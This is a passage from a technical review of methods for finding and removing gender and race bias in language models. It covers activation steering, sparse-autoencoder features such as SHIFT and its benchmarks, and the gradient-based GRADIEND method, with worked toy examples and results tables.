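It is also unclear why steering works so much better in some models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B started with the same bias score and the same correlation of 0.98, but ended with scores of 0.32 and 0.02 respectively. Correlation therefore doesn't explain the difference between them, although Cyberey and colleagues suggest that a higher correlation predicts a larger reduction. They also suggest that steering is less effective when the cluster of scores around zero is wide, but Granite-3.1-8B had the narrowest cluster and its bias score was still 0.24 after steering.

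### One quantity in every role

A bigger problem is that the disparity score is used both to find the direction and to evaluate it. The score determines how the prompts are sorted and weighted and which layer is selected, and both r and the bias score are calculated from it. The test sentences are new, so memorisation can't explain the results. But a direction that makes "female" more likely than "male" as the next word would do well on all these measures, even if the model used it for nothing else. This is a serious possibility because the selected layers are late. One way to check would be to compare v with the difference between the model's output vectors for "female" and "male".

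The prompts also ask about gender outright, and many of the sentences state it. When a sentence contains "she", a disparity score near 1 is a correct answer, not bias. A bias score of 0.02 for Mistral-Nemo-12B means the steered model hardly favours "female" over "male" even for such sentences. On this task, steering has removed much of the model's ability to report gender along with any stereotypes, and the validation results don't separate the two effects.

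*GGSS* (2026) tested for this side effect directly in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It prompted steered models to identify the perceived gender and race of people in pictures. At the strength that minimised bias, the models identified the targeted attribute much less often from close-ups of faces. At moderate strength they could still identify it, and much of the reduction in bias remained. Steering one attribute left recognition of the other intact in all four models. The method and the kind of data are different, but the result suggests that reducing bias doesn't always require removing an attribute completely.

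### Transfer to pronouns and occupations

Tests on other tasks provide stronger evidence because the researchers did not use those tasks to find the direction. Cyberey and colleagues applied the direction from the gender question, unchanged, to two other tasks.

One test set was Winogenerated, a large set of sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." The prompt offers a female, a male and a neutral pronoun. Removing the gender component in Qwen-1.8B made the neutral pronoun the most likely on average over about 1,200 sentences, and the female and male pronouns about equally likely. A positive λ raised the probability of the female pronoun and a negative λ raised that of the male pronoun, while large values of either sign made the neutral pronoun less likely. Ministral-8B was a second test model.

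The direction therefore affects pronouns in sentences about occupations, which a correlation alone couldn't show. However, a model that always chose "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could also give the two pronouns equal probability on average. The rise in the neutral pronoun's probability is evidence against this, but only the gap between "he" and "she" in each sentence can rule it out.

In the earlier version of the paper, Cyberey and colleagues also re-centred the activations for the transfer to Winogenerated, by subtracting the average activation of a sample of Winogenerated sentences. A new task changes the instruction, the format and the type of sentence, which can shift every activation by a similar amount. The projections then shift too, so a projection of zero no longer means neutral. If the four activations in the example all moved by (3, 0), even the sentence about the assertive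 colleague would appear female. The revised version reports the Winogenerated results without this step. Anyone who reuses the method on a new task should still check where its neutral inputs lie, which takes only an unlabelled sample.

The other task was to answer the question "What does [name] work as at the [industry/place]?" The names came from lists of 100 female, 100 male and 100 gender-neutral first names, and the workplaces from nine industries. No other word in the prompt indicates gender. Before steering, Qwen-1.8B's answers for female and male names differed most for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Steering substantially reduced the gap for most of the common job titles. Some vaguer titles became more frequent, such as "healthcare professional" for male names.

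The projections were also positive for female names, negative for male names, and closest to zero for gender-neutral names. This is the study's strongest evidence that the direction does more than switch between two answer words, because the task never mentions gender and the measured outcome is a job title.

Longer outputs suggest that the direction encodes gender stereotypes as well as gender itself. When Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B to describe a man called Robert, the unsteered model made him an engineer. With λ = 30, Robert became a woman who worked in marketing for a fashion company and wore sheath dresses or pencil skirts. Steering overrode the gender stated in the prompt and added a stereotyped job and wardrobe. These are single samples, and the model's answers vary, but they are consistent with Limisiewicz and colleagues' measurements, which showed that factual and stereotypical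 gender are entangled in Llama models.

Most of the transfer evidence comes from Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of the eight models. It is also the model in which the weighted method and difference-in-means tied, at the same layer. The results therefore support the claim that a gender direction can transfer, but they give little reason to think the weighted direction transfers better than the difference-in-means direction.

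It is uncertain how far steering directions transfer in general. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, computed eight directions, for attributes such as age, gender and race, from part of BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. With settings tuned on BBQ, the average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test called CLEAR-Bias, and 1% on StereoSet, which measures preferences for stereotyped sentences. These directions come from a different procedure, but the drop is a reason not to generalise from two tasks.

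### From gender to race

Cyberey and colleagues applied the same method to race, using different data. They gave the model texts in African American Language and versions of the same content in White Mainstream English, and asked it to infer the speaker's most likely race from the dialect. The disparity score was the probability of words such as "Black" and "African" minus that of "White" and "Caucasian". They raised the sorting threshold to 0.1 and built the direction from 1,000 prompts in each dialect. They also sampled the rarer scores more often, because some models were heavily skewed towards one answer.

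In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, projections onto the resulting direction correlated strongly with the disparity scores. Removing the direction brought the average probabilities of the two groups close together, and changing λ moved them apart again as expected. This shows that the procedure isn't specific to gender. But the tests again measured only the model's answers to the question used to find the direction. A model whose answers no longer link a dialect to a race may still treat speakers of that dialect differently in tasks these tests don't cover, such as rating their writing.

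The race direction also reduces a complex attribute to a contrast between two groups, as Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a model can look fair on gender and fair on race while remaining biased against a group defined by both, such as Black women. This warning applies to any method that uses one direction per attribute.

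## Gender features found by sparse autoencoders

The gender directions described so far all depend on gendered words that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require these words. It learns from ordinary text to break a model's activations into thousands of features, and a person or a program then looks for the ones related to gender.

### How activations become features

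An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE takes an activation a from one layer, converts it into a much longer list of numbers f, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as

f = ReLU(W_E a + b_E) and â = W_D f + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W_E and W_D and the vectors b_E and b_D. Each column of W_D is a direction in activation space. A feature consists of one such direction and the matching entry of f, which is the feature's strength at the current token. Training minimises two losses:

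- Reconstruction: |a − â|². The rebuilt activation should be close to the original.
- Sparsity: λ Σ f_i. The strengths should add up to as little as possible, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much this counts.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had entries, but in the residual stream only about 50 to 110 features were active at a given token on average. Other SAEs keep the k largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies an SAE of this kind to the text encoder of an image generator to capture patterns related to gender and profession.

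The sparsity loss also affects which features an SAE learns. In this invented example, the first entry of an activation represents gender and the second represents nursing, and "She is a nurse" has the activation (3, 4). A "female" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "nursing" feature with direction (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a sparsity loss of 7λ. A single "female nurse" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also do so with a strength of 5, for a loss of 5λ. If female nurses are common enough in the training text, the SAE may therefore learn a feature for the stereotyped combination.

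### Naming the features

Neither loss has a term for gender, so features are linked to gender only when someone names them. To name a feature, a person can read the texts in which it is strongest, or a language model can describe those texts. Researchers can also search for the features that carry a known attribute, but this requires labelled examples, which the training did not use.

The best-known example is from 2024, when Anthropic reported a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to discussions of gender bias in professions. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists it as "Gender bias awareness", number 24442848, which gives an idea of the size of the dictionary (the full set of features).

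A feature for discussions of gender bias doesn't necessarily produce gender bias. To test how features affect a model's output, Anthropic steered 29 of them and ran two evaluations of social bias, covering 11 types, and two of general capability. Strengthening a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias, although the word "awareness" in the feature's name suggests otherwise. Moderate steering left other capabilities intact, but stronger steering reduced them, sometimes until the model was unusable.

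Names can also mislead when they come from the texts in which a feature is strongest, a practice that *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to. Claude 3 Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active, at lower strengths, in texts unrelated to the bridge. A feature that a researcher calls "female" after reading its top twenty examples could likewise respond mainly to something else.

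### Grammatical gender across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that several languages share. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using mostly English text. For each language and grammatical property, they then trained a labelled probe and selected the 32 features with the largest estimated effect on its output.

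Up to half of the selected features were the same across languages. One of them, feature 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues then removed shared features by setting them to zero. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy across all grammatical properties in Llama 3 to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the effect.

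They also changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French and German. This often changed the gender of the translation, for instance from a feminine to a masculine pronoun, and rarely affected tense or number. However, they measured the change with the same probes that had selected the features, and some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model produced.

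These findings don't show social bias. As Stańczak's distinction implies, a feature for grammatical gender may respond to the French word for "table", which is feminine, as well as to words for women. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test whether their gender features also respond to words like "nurse" and "engineer", or whether changing only those features alters the pronouns the model uses for people in those jobs.

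### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The most detailed test of gender features comes from Marks and colleagues. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender, and made two sets from it:

- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly.
- The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender gives no information about profession.

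They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using the ambiguous set. It could succeed by reading gender, profession or both. They then applied a method called SHIFT, which removes the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each feature's strength were zero. The estimate multiplies the feature's gradient by the change in its strength. Because gradients describe only small changes, Marks and colleagues averaged them over ten points between the actual strength and zero.
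2. Keep the features with large estimated effects. There were 67.
3. Inspect each one, looking at the texts in which it is strongest and the words whose probabilities change most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
4. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set with the features still removed.

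One removed feature responded to female-associated words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another feature, which was kept, responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

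| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

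The original classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and with retraining, the classifier matched the profession accuracy of one trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted every label in the ambiguous set during retraining, but the new classifier hardly used it, which suggests that profession had become much easier to read from the activations than gender.

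The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It also needs no balanced data, but it removed less of the dependence on gender. Using neurons, the individual entries of the model's internal vectors, worked worse still, although Marks and colleagues selected them with gender labels. They could not select neurons by inspection because almost none made sense to a human reader. The features chosen by inspection did as well on profession as those chosen with labels, and better on the worst group.

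The experiment shows that Pythia-70M's activations carry gender and profession in features separate enough to remove one and keep the other. But the biased predictions came from a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on skewed data. They didn't test whether the model's own predictions, such as "she" after "the nurse", depend on the same 55 features. They argue that SHIFT can work even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, but here they knew it, which probably made the inspection easier.

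### How much the autoencoder contributed

Many features in the classifier's circuit simply detect gendered pronouns and names, so a much cruder method might have done as well. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that SAEs aren't needed for this dataset, since deleting gendered words from the biographies is competitive with SHIFT. Its experiments cover only a version of Pythia-70M, although its main criticism is about the dataset.

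Defenders of SHIFT can argue that it might succeed where word deletion would fail, on text in which no single word reveals gender. They may be right, but results on Bias in Bios can't show whether they are. If SHIFT works on this dataset because it amounts to deleting words, it could fail in the same cases as word deletion. A better test would use biographies with no pronouns, names or other explicitly gendered words, where only hobbies, schools or style indicate gender.

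Later work has improved on the original scores without resolving this question. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with specialised ones trained for rare concepts. Profession accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Part of the gain may come from how the features were chosen. That study selected them automatically using labels from the balanced set, whereas the 76.0% matches the result Marks and colleagues got through human inspection. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selected features by training a sparse linear classifier on their strengths. It reports profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's and gender accuracy near 50%, with fewer features and much less computing time.

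### Features that split or get absorbed

A dictionary may represent gender with several features, none of which covers it fully. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for women, while a larger one has separate features for female first names, "she" and family words such as "daughter". Someone who finds and removes only the feature for first names leaves most of the gender information in place.

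Karvonen and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", activating a feature for each is redundant, so the sparsity loss favours a "pig" feature plus a feature for all mammals except pigs. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a "female" feature could fail to activate on "waitress" because the "waitress" feature already implies "female".

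The effect on bias research could be serious. In the nurse example, suppose the dictionary has features for "female", "nursing" and "female nurse", and only the last is active for "She is a nurse". Setting the "female" feature to zero would leave the activation unchanged at (3, 4), so all the gender information would remain in a case that fits the stereotype. Removing the "female nurse" feature would remove the gender information, but also the nursing information.

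Measurements on real models suggest that identifying a concept often takes several features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B on classification tasks such as profession, topic and language. Accuracy was 72% with the best single feature for each task and 85% with the best five. The tasks don't include gender, which could be easier or harder to isolate.

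Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of generality at once, so a broad "female" feature can remain alongside narrower ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Larger SAEs generally reconstructed activations better, but most types became worse at removing an unwanted attribute as they grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

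### Benchmarks for removing an attribute

The removal score in that comparison is spurious correlation removal (SCR), an automated version of the Bias in Bios experiment. A program trains a biased classifier, finds the features that matter most to a second classifier trained on the unwanted attribute, and sets those features to zero. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means this recovers all the accuracy lost to the unwanted correlation, and 0 means it recovers none. SHIFT without retraining would score about 0.86, because it raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the most it could be expected to reach was 93.0%.

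Typical SCR scores are much lower. The SAE that Chanin tested scored 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. The comparison is loose because Marks and colleagues used a different model and different data. Part of the gap may also arise because SCR uses a single SAE at one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues removed features throughout the model.

Chanin also found that SCR is a poor guide to SAE quality. He built artificial activations from known features to check which SAEs had recovered them. With ten features removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SAEs whose dictionaries matched the true features more closely tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). In two of four SAEs trained on a real model, the score with ten features removed fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR. His results weaken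 the case for Matryoshka SAEs to the extent that it rests on this score.

SCR measures whether removing features helped a particular classifier, which can be useful in itself. But if imperfect dictionaries can beat a perfect one, as the audit suggests, successful removal doesn't show that the removed features are the ones the model uses.

Another benchmark, RAVEL, tests whether an edit can change one attribute without changing others. Part of it covers Nobel laureates' gender, field and country of birth. A program learns from examples which features to copy from one person to another, and the score averages its success at changing the chosen attribute and preserving the rest. Chanin measured 0.71 for the same SAE, while a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues used as a reference reached 0.87. RAVEL's scores varied much less than SCR's when Chanin repeated the test, but they combine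 results for laureates and cities, so they don't isolate gender.

### Missing features, single layers and temporary changes

A dictionary may also contain no usable gender feature. SAEs can only find what the model encodes linearly, and they never reconstruct activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues' SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance. When researchers remove features, they usually add this missing part back so that nothing else changes, but any gender information in it then remains. One remedy is to train specialised SAEs, and *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that these captured more of what the general SAE had missed. But someone must choose their subject beforehand, and SAEs were attractive partly because they didn't require this. GRADIEND goes further by training a single feature for a chosen attribute.

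Which features appear may depend on chance. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when someone retrains the same SAE from different random starting values. A gender feature in one dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in another dictionary for the same model. He also cites work in which random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including causal edits. Both findings are reasons to check whether a result holds across several dictionaries.

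Each SAE covers only one location in the model, so a gender feature at layer 12 doesn't show where the information came from or whether later layers use it. To address this, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for a six-layer model, one for the initial token vectors and three for each layer. The compute needed rises steeply for larger models, although many researchers can now use public collections such as Gemma Scope instead of training their own SAEs.

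Setting features to zero is a form of steering, so its effect lasts only while the model runs. This makes experiments easy to reverse, and a user can adjust the strength for each task. However, Chanin cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which SAE features did worse at steering than two simpler methods, prompting and difference-in-means.

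## How a one-number feature is trained from prediction gradients

GRADIEND (gradient encoder-decoder) learns its single feature from prediction gradients instead of activations, and it outputs a change to the model's weights. Drechsel and Herbold first posted the method in February 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They tested it on seven models: two sizes of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

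### Two gradients for one sentence

In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the factual target is "she", which the name supports, and the alternative target is "he". The model's training error has a different gradient for each:

- The factual gradient, g_fact, treats "she" as the correct word.
- The alternative gradient, g_alt, treats "he" as the correct word.
- The gradient difference is g_diff = g_fact − g_alt.

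If the name is Bob, the targets swap, so g_fact treats "he" as correct.

The subtraction removes whatever the two gradients have in common. Making either pronoun more probable means, among other things, making all the nouns and verbs less probable in that position, and this has nothing to do with gender. Because the error for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, the difference for Alice's sentence is

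g_diff = −(gradient of log[p(she)/p(he)]).

The logarithm in this formula measures how much more probable "she" is than "he". If "she" has a probability of 0.6 and "he" has 0.3, it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The scores of all other words cancel in the ratio, so g_diff reflects only the relative probability of the two pronouns.

Adding a small multiple of g_diff to the weights makes the factual pronoun less probable relative to the alternative. This favours "he" for Alice and "she" for Bob.

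### From a gradient to one number and back

GRADIEND learns to predict g_diff from g_fact, with only one number in between. For a model with n weights, the encoder is

h = tanh(W_e·g_fact + b_e).

The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The decoder turns h back into a list of n numbers:

ĝ = h·W_d + b_d.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, |ĝ − g_diff|². W_e, W_d and b_d have n entries each and b_e is a single number, so GRADIEND has 3n + 1 parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3.2 billion weights, that is roughly 9.6 billion parameters, three times the size of the language model.

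The decoder's outputs all lie on one straight line in weight space, which passes through b_d in the direction of W_d. GRADIEND can therefore represent what the training texts contain only as a position on that line.

The feature value h also differs from an SAE feature, which has a strength at every token. h describes a prediction, because computing the gradient requires choosing a position and a target word. During training, the name and the target always agree in gender ("she" follows Alice and "he" follows Bob), so a value near +1 could reflect either the name or the target.

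### Why the number separates the classes

The loss contains no class label, yet h ends up with opposite signs for female and male examples. The published equations suggest why, but the argument below is a derivation from them under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental result.

Let class A be female contexts and class B male contexts, with mean gradient differences m_A and m_B. Suppose the encoder gives exactly +1 for A and −1 for B. The decoder then has two possible outputs, b_d + W_d for A and b_d − W_d for B. The single vector with the smallest average squared distance to a group of vectors is their mean, so the best outputs are m_A and m_B. Solving for the two unknowns gives

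W_d = (m_A − m_B)/2 and b_d = (m_A + m_B)/2.

In a toy model with three weights, let m_A = (3, 1, 0) and m_B = (−1, 1, 0). Then W_d = (2, 0, 0) and b_d = (1, 1, 0). The decoder outputs (3, 1, 0) for h = +1 and (−1, 1, 0) for h = −1, so it reproduces both means exactly.

If h had the same value for both classes, the decoder could produce only one vector. The best choice would be (1, 1, 0), which misses each mean by 2 in the first entry, giving a squared error of 4. Separating the classes removes this error, so training pushes h towards different values for the two classes.

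The same calculation shows how the method could fail. Suppose the third entry of g_diff is +3 for half of the sentences and −3 for the rest, for a reason unrelated to gender, such as tense. Using h for gender still lowers the average squared error by 4, but using it for tense lowers the error by 9. A tense feature would then give the lowest loss, if the encoder could detect tense from g_fact. CCS had the same weakness with the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts.

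Drechsel and Herbold's training procedure makes this outcome less likely. Each training step uses a batch of 32 texts with the same target class, and GRADIEND receives one gradient for the whole batch. If the 32 texts are independent, averaging shrinks the variance due to tense from 9 to about 0.28, while the difference between the classes does not shrink. If each batch instead contained 16 female and 16 male texts, the average would be (1, 1, 0) every time and h would have nothing to separate. The class labels therefore matter to the result even though they never appear in the loss.

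Averaging may help less with gender than this suggests. Drechsel and Herbold fill each sentence template with as many names as there are texts in a batch. If the copies of a template share a batch, averaging cancels differences between names but not between sentences.

The loss also does not determine the sign of h. Giving −1 to class A and +1 to class B, with W_d reversed, fits the data equally well. Drechsel and Herbold fix the orientation after training so that the alphabetically first class gets the positive values, which makes female +1 and male −1.

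### What the decoder's two vectors do

In the toy model, a small weight change v changes the lead of "she" by −m_A·v in female contexts and by +m_B·v in male ones. The gap between the two leads measures how much the pronoun depends on the name, and the last column gives the amount by which each vector would change that gap.

| Change in the weights | Lead of "she" after Alice | Lead of "she" after Bob | Average lead | Gap |
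|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × W_d = (0.2, 0, 0) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 × b_d = (0.1, 0.1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Second weight only: (0, 0.1, 0) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Adding W_d makes "he" more likely after both names, and subtracting it makes "she" more likely. Raising the second weight makes "he" more likely after Alice and "she" more likely after Bob, which weakens the link between name and pronoun without changing the average.

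The vector b_d mainly weakens this link, but in the example it also shifts the prediction towards "he". The first weight matters three times as much after Alice as after Bob, so its effects on the two classes do not cancel in the mean. In general, among weight changes of the same length, W_d lowers the average lead fastest and b_d closes the gap fastest. The two effects are fully separate only if the vectors are at right angles.

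This reading fits Drechsel and Herbold's finding that b_d alone, the decoder's output for h = 0, gave a suitable direction for debiasing BERT. However, b_d weakens the link between a woman's name and "she", which is factual gender information. A model that loses this link is less accurate when it predicts pronouns for a name like Alice, and it does not necessarily stereotype nurses any less.

### Names, pronouns and filters

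The gender data consist of sentence templates with one slot for a name and another for a pronoun. The researchers' group, aieng-lab, published the dataset with a description, *GENTER (GEnder Name TEmplates with pRonouns)*, which includes the example "NAME asked, not sounding as if PRONOUN cared about the answer".

To fill the name slot, Drechsel and Herbold started with 133,910 names from government records in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They kept the 1,697 most common and dropped 67 that both women and men use, such as Skyler. They then checked the rest by hand and removed 232 that have another meaning, which left 1,398. aieng-lab gives Christian, Drew, Florence and Mercedes as examples of names with another meaning.

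The sentences come from BookCorpus, a collection of fiction. Wikipedia was less suitable because so many of its sentences are about famous people. A model may know that a particular musician called Jackson was a man, so its choice of pronoun would reveal little about first names. The filters kept a sentence only if it met these conditions:

- It has at least 50 characters and contains exactly one first name, which must be on the list.
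- The pronoun that matches the name occurs at least once, always after the name.
- The other pronoun does not occur, and neither do words such as "her", "his" and "himself".
- It contains no gendered noun, such as "actress", from a list of 2,421.

This produced 83,772 sentence templates, which Drechsel and Herbold then filtered with a BERT model. They put 50 female and 50 male names into each template and kept the template only if the model ranked the matching pronoun first for all 100 names. About a third of the templates, 27,031, passed.

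The filters make the name the only obvious clue to the pronoun, which is better suited to studying how a model represents gender than to studying bias. They removed any template where the context, such as an engine or a baby, led the judge to the stereotypical pronoun for even one of the 100 names. This excluded the contexts in which stereotypes are strong enough to override a name, so GRADIEND learns mainly from factual gender.

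### Race and religion

Drechsel and Herbold prepared the data for race and religion more simply. They took English Wikipedia sentences that contain a word from an existing list and masked that word. The listed words are grouped in triples, such as Europe, Africa and Asia for White, Black and Asian. SentDebias used similar triples for religion. The factual target is the original word, and the alternative target comes from another class. Each GRADIEND handles two classes, so race and religion need three each.

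| Class | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Asian | 9,779 |
| Black | 18,073 |
| White | 20,152 |
| Christian | 19,653 |
| Jewish | 4,945 |
| Muslim | 4,043 |

In one of the religion examples, the missing word follows "Cathedrals of the Roman Catholic". Only "Church" fits, and predicting it shows knowledge of buildings rather than prejudice against a group. The race lists have a similar problem, because the contrast between "Europe" and "Africa" is at least partly about geography. A feature trained on these sentences may separate its classes very well and still be weak evidence of how the model treats Black or Muslim people.

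Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that they controlled these data less carefully than the gender data. For example, they did not separate "Christian" as a religious term from the first name, or "black" and "white" as racial terms from the colours. They consider such data good enough for identifying a feature, but recommend strict controls when using that feature to rewrite a model.

### How much supervision this involves

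Drechsel and Herbold describe the learning as unsupervised. That is accurate for the loss, and GRADIEND meets the definition of an unsupervised probe. But class labels enter at several other points:

1. The name records and word lists assign every example to a class.
2. The class determines which target is factual and which is alternative.
3. Every batch contains one target class.
4. The correlation between h and the class labels on validation data decides which version of the network to keep.
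5. The labels decide which class gets the positive sign.

A labelled probe would need no more information than this, and the word lists could label its examples automatically too, so GRADIEND saves no annotation work. Its advantage is the decoder, which gives a weight change that a researcher can apply and test.

Given this derivation, someone who knows the classes could also calculate W_d and b_d without training, from the average gradient difference for each class. This is difference-in-means applied to gradients, and the result should be close to the trained decoder if h is near ±1 for almost every example. The trained encoder would still be useful because it can score predictions whose class is unknown, but comparing the trained decoder with this method would show how much training improves the weight change.

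The group's later software still separates supervised from unsupervised training. aieng-lab's *Training Arguments*, a guide to the software's settings, lists supervised baseline modes that train only the encoder or only the decoder. The software can also use a run's loss, which needs no labels, to determine whether the run has succeeded, although it uses the correlation by default.

### Which weights are included

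GRADIEND uses the gradients of nearly all the model's weights, including the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors, and the attention and MLP weights in every layer. A single SAE covers much less of the model. Drechsel and Herbold leave out only the prediction head, which converts the final vector into word probabilities, because otherwise a change in bias might come from the head alone and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

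The exclusion may be incomplete. BERT and GPT-2 normally use the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. The gradient for the embeddings can then include the effect of the output step, and its entries for "she" and "he" might directly identify the target word. This is an inference from how such models usually work. The later software lets users restrict GRADIEND to chosen layers, so one could leave out the embeddings and check whether h still separates the classes.

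### Failed runs and how the best run is chosen

Training takes 23,653 steps for gender, which is the number of templates in the training set. For race and religion, it takes 2,500 steps per pair of classes. A single gender run on Nvidia A100 processors took between 3.5 hours for DistilBERT and 24 hours for the instruction-tuned Llama.

PyTorch normally draws a layer's starting values from a range that depends on its number of inputs. The decoder has only one input, h, so its starting values would lie between −1 and 1, far too large for reconstructing gradients. Drechsel and Herbold instead use the encoder's range for both the encoder and the decoder, which is −0.0001 to 0.0001 with 100 million weights. They report that this improved the results.

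Even so, some gender runs fail, with both classes ending up at the same end of the scale instead of at opposite ends. The first few steps determine whether this happens. Runs failed most often with RoBERTa, and failure depended on the learning rate and the random starting values. Drechsel and Herbold leave the cause to future research.

The flat ends of the tanh curve may explain this. The slope of tanh is 1 − h², which is about 0.02 at h = 0.99, so the encoder's weights receive only a fiftieth of the gradient they would get at h = 0. If the early steps push both classes to 0.99, the encoder has little chance to recover, and the decoder can then do no better than the constant output (1, 1, 0) from the toy example.

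Drechsel and Herbold trained three versions of each gender GRADIEND from different random starting values to avoid failed runs. They checked the correlation between h and the class labels every 250 steps, kept the best checkpoint of each run, then picked the best run. They trained only one version per pair for race and religion.

Selecting runs by correlation partly accounts for high correlations on new data, even though the test sentences are separate. The selection also never checks the decoder, which Drechsel and Herbold say is harder to evaluate, so the run with the best-separated classes might not produce the most useful weight change.

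Storage can also limit the validation data. The validation gradients for the smaller BERT take up about 270 GB, so Drechsel and Herbold used only 5% of the validation templates, or about 34, for the Llama models. One remedy is to drop the least important weights before training. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) estimates each weight's importance from a few sample gradients and keeps the top 10%. On one feature, this cut memory use to about a third without clearly harming the encoder or the decoder.

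### Changes for causal models

For GPT-2 and Llama, Drechsel and Herbold cut the sentence off before the pronoun, so the model receives "Alice explained the vision as best" and predicts the next token. They also prompt the instruction-tuned Llama to return only the next word. The remaining steps are unchanged.

The shortened task is reliable only if the target is a single token, or if its first token carries most of the meaning. "He" and "she" are single tokens in all seven models. But Llama splits many race and religion words into pieces, and the first piece may be only a letter or two. Drechsel and Herbold think this is probably why the Llama encoders separated races and religions less well than genders.

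In other tasks, the text before a word is not enough to predict it. The German word for "the" depends on the gender and case of a noun that comes after it. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) therefore added a small classifier to the causal models to predict the article from the average activation over the next few tokens (three for the German GPT-2 and five for Llama). They froze the language model while training the classifier, so that GRADIEND would analyse the original model and not the effects of extra training. The classifier's accuracy was mediocre, and they suspect this caused some of the differences between causal and masked models in their results.

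### When the factual gradient almost vanishes

In the German study, Drechsel and colleagues also changed the encoder's input from the factual gradient to the alternative gradient, but kept the gradient difference as the target. Models often give the correct article a probability close to one, which leaves the factual gradient close to zero and makes training unstable.

The formulas show why this helps. Suppose a model splits all its probability between "she" and "he" and gives "she" probability p after Alice. Then g_fact = (1 − p)·g_diff and g_alt = −p·g_diff.

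| Probability of "she" | Factual gradient | Alternative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 × g_diff | −0.60 × g_diff |
| 0.90 | 0.10 × g_diff | −0.90 × g_diff |
| 0.99 | 0.01 × g_diff | −0.99 × g_diff |

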